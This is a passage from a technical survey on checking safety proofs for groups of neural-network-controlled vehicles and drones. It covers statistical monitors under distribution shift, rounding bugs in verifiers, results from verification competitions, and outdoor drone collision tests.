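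The monitor assigns a margin to each run, positive if the run meets the specification and negative if it does not. It predicts the rest of the run with a neural network, computes the margin of the predicted run, and subtracts a calibrated bound on the prediction error. If the result is positive, the group meets the specification with probability at least 1 − δ.

To allow for changed conditions, the analyst assumes that the new distribution of runs is within a distance ε of the old one. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With K calibration runs, the limit then moves from rank (K + 1)(1 − δ) to rank (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), each rounded up, because a share ε of new runs could have arbitrarily large errors, which leaves only δ − ε for ordinary misses.

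With a failure allowance of 5 percent, a finite limit requires at least 19 calibration runs if there is no shift, 33 if ε = 0.02, and 99 if ε = 0.04. If ε is 0.05 or more, no number of runs gives a finite limit.

Zhao and colleagues tested groups of 5, 7 and 10 simulated drones with a failure allowance of 20 percent. They lowered the drones' reference speed by less than 2 percent, from 6 to 5.9, and estimated shifts of 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145, respectively. For five drones, the shift used up most of the allowance, so the monitor had to use roughly the 94th percentile of the calibration errors instead of the 80th. Without the correction, the limit held in fewer than the required 80 percent of runs.

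Zhao and colleagues estimated ε, the allowance for a shift between calibration and deployment, by comparing the calibration runs with 500 runs at the new speed. They use this estimate only to validate their method, and in practice the user chooses ε. An analyst who had 500 runs from the real deployment could calibrate on those directly, with no allowance for a shift. The user cannot tell from the calibration data whether the chosen ε is large enough, so a stated probability of safety means little without ε and the reasons for its value.

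### Scale, rare failures and adversaries

The main argument for statistical methods is that they scale better. The slides for *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* state that symbolic verification does not scale to groups of learned agents. Zhao and colleagues' most precise monitor took 23 s to calibrate for five drones and 47 s for ten, and then less than 0.1 s to check a run. Gates and colleagues' joint computation of reachable sets, which is a different task, took more than 11 hours for five vehicles and half a second of motion. Sampling also needs no equations for the cameras, the networks or the dynamics.

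As the slides acknowledge, this advantage depends on data that are both realistic and easy to collect. Nineteen simulator runs may take little effort, but they support a claim only about the simulator. Supporting the same claim about real vehicles would take nineteen independent runs with ten of them, which is a substantial test programme.

Even with good data, a failure rate of 5 percent per run is far too high for most vehicles. A limit that fails in at most one run in a million requires 999,999 calibration runs. Rare joint failures are the hardest to find because they occur only when several agents err in a particular combination. If such a combination occurs in 1 percent of runs, 59 test runs will miss it more often than not. A 95 percent guarantee can still be correct in that case, but it doesn't limit how severe the failures in the remaining runs are, which could range from a slightly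 larger gap to a collision of all ten vehicles.

A probabilistic guarantee assumes that nobody selects the runs, so it can fail against an attacker who finds conditions under which the limit fails and reproduces them every time. An allowance ε covers such an attack only if the attack changes the distribution by less than ε, and a hostile agent that takes part in every run can change it almost completely. The worst-case part of the analysis should therefore treat that agent's commands as a disturbance with physical limits. Calibration can still bound the camera noise that nobody controls.

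## Checking the proof against software and real vehicles

Software produces these proofs, and each one is about a model. A bug or rounding error can make the software return a false proof, although the method is sound. Even a correct proof guarantees nothing about a real vehicle that behaves in ways the model leaves out.

### Rounding, tolerances and bugs

The theory uses exact numbers, but computers round them. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore gives 100 million, and subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. Subtracting 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that two computers can get different outputs from the same network because the result depends on the order of operations.

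Suppose follower 1's network adds 100 million to the perceived gap error and then subtracts it again before applying the usual rule. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so a verifier could prove that the gap error halves at every step under perfect perception. In single precision, every gap error below 4 m is rounded to zero, so the follower never corrects such an error.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to construct networks that make a verifier return wrong results. Training is unlikely to produce such a network, but they also found inputs to an ordinarily trained network that contradicted the results of a complete verifier, which in exact arithmetic can prove every true claim about a network.

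A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The deployed network rounds too, so the analyst has to add the network's largest possible rounding error to the surrogate's limit ε.

ReBAR finds each face of its polygon by solving a minimisation problem. While a mixed-integer solver runs, it keeps the best solution found so far and a proven lower bound on the minimum. If the analyst stops the solver early, only the bound is safe to use, because a face based on the best solution may cut off dangerous states. Solvers also accept solutions that break a constraint by a small tolerance, often about one millionth, so the analyst should move each face outward to allow for this.

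Ordinary programming errors are harder to allow for. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran general software verifiers on 912 neural network problems with known answers. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and 3 percent were wrong. More than a third of the definite verdicts from one tool, Pinaka, were false alarms. About 17 percent of the definite verdicts from another, PeSCo, were false claims of safety, which are more dangerous.

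*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to expose bugs, found soundness bugs in major commercial tools that engineers rely on to approve hardware designs. Its author argues for testing verifiers this way but is not fully convinced that their bugs pose much danger in practice.

### What the competitions measure

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem asks whether a network's outputs meet a requirement for all inputs in a given set. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. A correct answer earned 10 points, and an incorrect one cost 150. These are the results for six of the tools:

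| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 94 percent of the problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. Tools incur penalties both for false proofs and for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes many of its penalties to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

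The absence of a penalty does not show that a proof is correct either. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 problems with vision transformers, the tool ACT reported a proof for every one, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The difference could reflect a real advance or a bug in ACT. The benchmark's designers removed most problems with counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, where other tools found eight counterexamples, ACT found one and received seven penalties.

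Problems with known answers are a better test of verifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to give wrong outputs at chosen inputs and correct outputs almost everywhere else, so that the usual searches miss the errors. Its first version hid 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. On the 60 problems in the 2026 edition, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one, although its own team had proposed the benchmark.

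The 2026 competition also changed how it checks counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

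None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains coupled agents, although they have yet to describe a few others. Most involve a single pass through one network. A new version of the competition's specification language allows several networks in one property, which would be enough to state a local certificate condition for two neighbouring vehicles.

The AINNCS category of ARCH-COMP, another annual competition, covers neural controllers in a closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and receive exact states. In one benchmark, a car follows another that brakes suddenly. All four tools proved, in 0.12 to 3.2 s, that the following car keeps a safe distance for 5 s. The lead car's motion is fixed in advance. In the other two-vehicle benchmarks,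 an aircraft meets an intruder on a constant course and a spacecraft docks with a passive one. The competition therefore doesn't test vehicles that react to each other or controllers with imperfect perception.

### Searching for a counterexample

The model's true worst case is at least as bad as the worst simulated run and no worse than the computed bound. For follower 4 in the line of vehicles, the worst run reaches a gap error of 0.675 m, and the bound computed from separate ranges is 1.4 m. The 1 m limit lies between them, so we cannot tell from these two figures alone whether follower 4 is safe.

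Follower 8's gap error can reach about 1.06 m, just outside the safe band. But if the camera errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2 m, the gap error has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 m, so millions of random runs would almost certainly miss the violation.

A directed search measures the smallest safety margin in a run, then changes the starting state and the errors in the direction that reduces it. For a neural network, the gradient gives this direction. The line of vehicles has linear dynamics, so the worst errors follow directly from the equations. In the worst case, all eight cameras first read 0.2 m too low for a long time. The cameras of followers 1 to 7 then switch to reading 0.2 m too high, starting at the front and moving back one vehicle every two steps, while follower 8's camera keeps reading low.

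When a computed set overlaps the unsafe set, an analyst can look for a real violation as follows:

1. Use a directed search or the solver's solution to propose a start and a sequence of errors that lead to the overlap.
2. Confirm that the start and every error lie within the assumed limits.
3. Run the original networks and equations of motion from that start.
4. If the run becomes unsafe, compute a narrow reachable set around this one run to rule out rounding as the cause.

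If the run stays safe, that candidate was spurious, but another one may be real. The analyst can then tighten the bounds or split the starting states and try again.

In ARCH-COMP's double pendulum example, one controller failed from a start with all four state variables at 1.3, and CORA and JuliaReach confirmed the failure with a reachable set around that run. For a second controller with looser safety limits, CORA's analysis was inconclusive, but CROWN-Reach proved it safe after splitting the starting states into 225 pieces. CORA's result was therefore due to its bounds, not to an unsafe controller.

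A violation confirmed in the model may not occur in the real system. For example, three tools proved that a single-pendulum controller was correct when it updated its command every 0.05 s. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model controllers that react continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption. Similarly, a perception contract may permit a sequence of errors that the real camera never makes. The analyst can try to reproduce the sequence on a test track, but needs new evidence before narrowing the contract.

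### Eight drones outdoors

Of 330 research papers on swarms that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, only 8 percent included outdoor experiments and 1 percent used more than three drones. They tested the exchange of boxes described earlier on eight small four-rotor drones, each with a Raspberry Pi computer, a GPS receiver and a low-power radio. Every half second, each drone computes a new 4 s box from its GPS estimate and error. It starts with a single 4 s time step, then repeatedly halves the step and redoes the calculation until about 5 ms have passed. It broadcasts the box with the time of the calculation so that the other drones can ignore expired boxes. If a box it receives overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends the all-clear.

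To test this, Phillips and colleagues interrupted a normal mission by ordering all drones to the same point at the same altitude. They report 140 outdoor vehicle flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones, and also 140 deliberate attempts to force a collision. The drones detected every attempt, on average 3.2 s before they would have collided, and avoided every collision.

If these attempts were independent, 140 successes would show with 95 percent confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 2.1 percent of such cases. But drones in the same flight share the weather, the radio channel and the command that sends them towards each other. Counting only the six swarm flights as independent raises that upper limit to 39 percent.

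A check took about 500 to 520 ms on average, including 300 to 500 ms for the broadcast. The program initially overran its 5 ms limit by about 10 ms because it began another round of calculation whenever any time was left. Phillips and colleagues corrected this by predicting how long the next round would take. They calculate that the onboard computer could handle thousands of drones, so the radio network limits the size of the swarm.

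In the second phase of the tests, the slowest broadcasts took between 1.9 and 2.8 s. A box that arrives after 2.8 s covers only the next 1.2 s. Two drones flying toward each other at their top speed of 10 m/s would then be 24 m apart, and each would have to brake at more than 4 m/s² to avoid the other.

#### Does the box contain the real drone?

The motion model assumes that each drone keeps its current velocity, within the error allowance. Phillips and colleagues mention measured accelerations, but their equation does not include them. The allowance appears to be 1.5 m for position and 1.5 m/s for velocity, so after 4 s the box of a hovering drone extends 7.5 m in each direction. A drone that accelerates from hover at 1 m/s² travels 8 m in those 4 s and leaves the box.

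The box is therefore a prediction that the drone renews every half second, not a proof of where the drone will be for the next 4 s. In the tests, the boxes grew as the drones gained speed, and the overlaps appeared early enough. A sound box would have to allow for every acceleration the drone might make. For accelerations of up to 3 m/s², the box would extend at least 24 m in each direction, and the boxes of eight drones would overlap almost constantly in a test area of 7,800 m².

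Even the smaller boxes can cause false alarms, each of which stops a drone until the ground station releases it. Each box covers the whole 4 s, so two drones that pass through the same place at different times also trigger an alarm. Phillips and colleagues planned the normal mission to avoid manoeuvres that would trigger false alarms, and they do not report a false alarm rate.

#### What does a missing message mean?

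On average, each drone received only about 60 percent of the messages it should have. If a message does not arrive, the program raises no alarm, just as it would if the situation were safe. Phillips and colleagues argue that the probability of at least one of five consecutive messages arriving is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent.

This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but a drone that is out of range or in a radio shadow can lose many messages in a row. The 99 percent figure also applies only to one drone listening to one other. Eight drones have 56 such links, and even with independent losses, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one link loses all five messages in a given run of five.

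Five messages must also arrive before the collision. If a box covers T seconds and a broadcast takes τ seconds, the time between messages can be at most (T − τ)/4. Phillips and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign, which would allow more time between messages when the radio is slower. With the minus sign, a typical delay of 0.5 s allows up to 0.875 s between messages, so their interval of 0.5 s is short enough. The longest delay, 2.8 s, would require an interval of 0.3 s or less.

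A safer rule would keep using a neighbour's last box until it expires, and then assume the neighbour could be anywhere it can physically reach. This would work only if the box were sound, and lost messages would cause more unnecessary stops.

#### Is braking safe?

Phillips and colleagues do not prove that braking prevents a collision. Such a proof would need a guaranteed minimum deceleration, a limit on the delay before braking starts, and evidence that the paths of all stopping drones stay apart. It would also have to cover the case where one drone brakes in front of another that has received no warning.

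The flights support the narrower conclusion that small drones can compute, exchange and compare boxes outdoors despite GPS error, wind and an unreliable radio network. They did not test learned controllers or cameras. ReBAR's online check accounts for the agents' neural networks, but Dong and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

### The order of a review

A reviewer of a claimed certificate should start with the questions that need little computation, because a wrong answer to any of them can make the later checks pointless.

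1. Does the property match the claim? In ARCH-COMP's aircraft benchmark, the pilot can choose among several accelerations after each piece of advice. For one initial climb rate, CORA proved safety if the pilot always chooses the middle value and found a violation if the pilot chooses the worst. The official requirement covers every choice, so a proof for the middle value does not meet it.
2. Does the proof cover all starting states? CORA's table marks the cart-pole benchmark as verified, but the proof covers only 40 percent of the specified range in each of four variables. That is less than 3 percent of the starting set's volume.
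3. Does the error bound hold in use? It has to include the perception network's own inaccuracy and any delay, and it has to cover whole runs of the group. The calibration data must come from the conditions in which the group will operate.
4. Do all inputs stay inside the surrogate's domain? The reviewer should compare the largest perceived values with the range on which the analyst proved ε, at every step and for every agent.
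5. Does the proof include the coupling? A neighbour that follows a script is not a neighbour that reacts. If one agent's proof assumes a limit on another's behaviour, some other proof must guarantee that limit without circular reasoning.
6. How long does the guarantee last? The reviewer should check whether the proof covers the motion between steps, and whether an invariant supports any claim beyond the last computed step.
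7. Are the numbers valid? The verifier should round outward and use the solver's proven limits, and the verified network must be the one the vehicles run. A second tool and a directed search for counterexamples can expose bugs. Ladner and colleagues name a stronger safeguard as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, which is to require verifiers to output proofs of their positive results.
8. What happens when an assumption fails in operation? The reviewer should list which assumptions the agents monitor, how they treat a missing message and whether their emergency action has its own proof. If the monitor is statistical, its stated probability also needs checking against the conditions of use.
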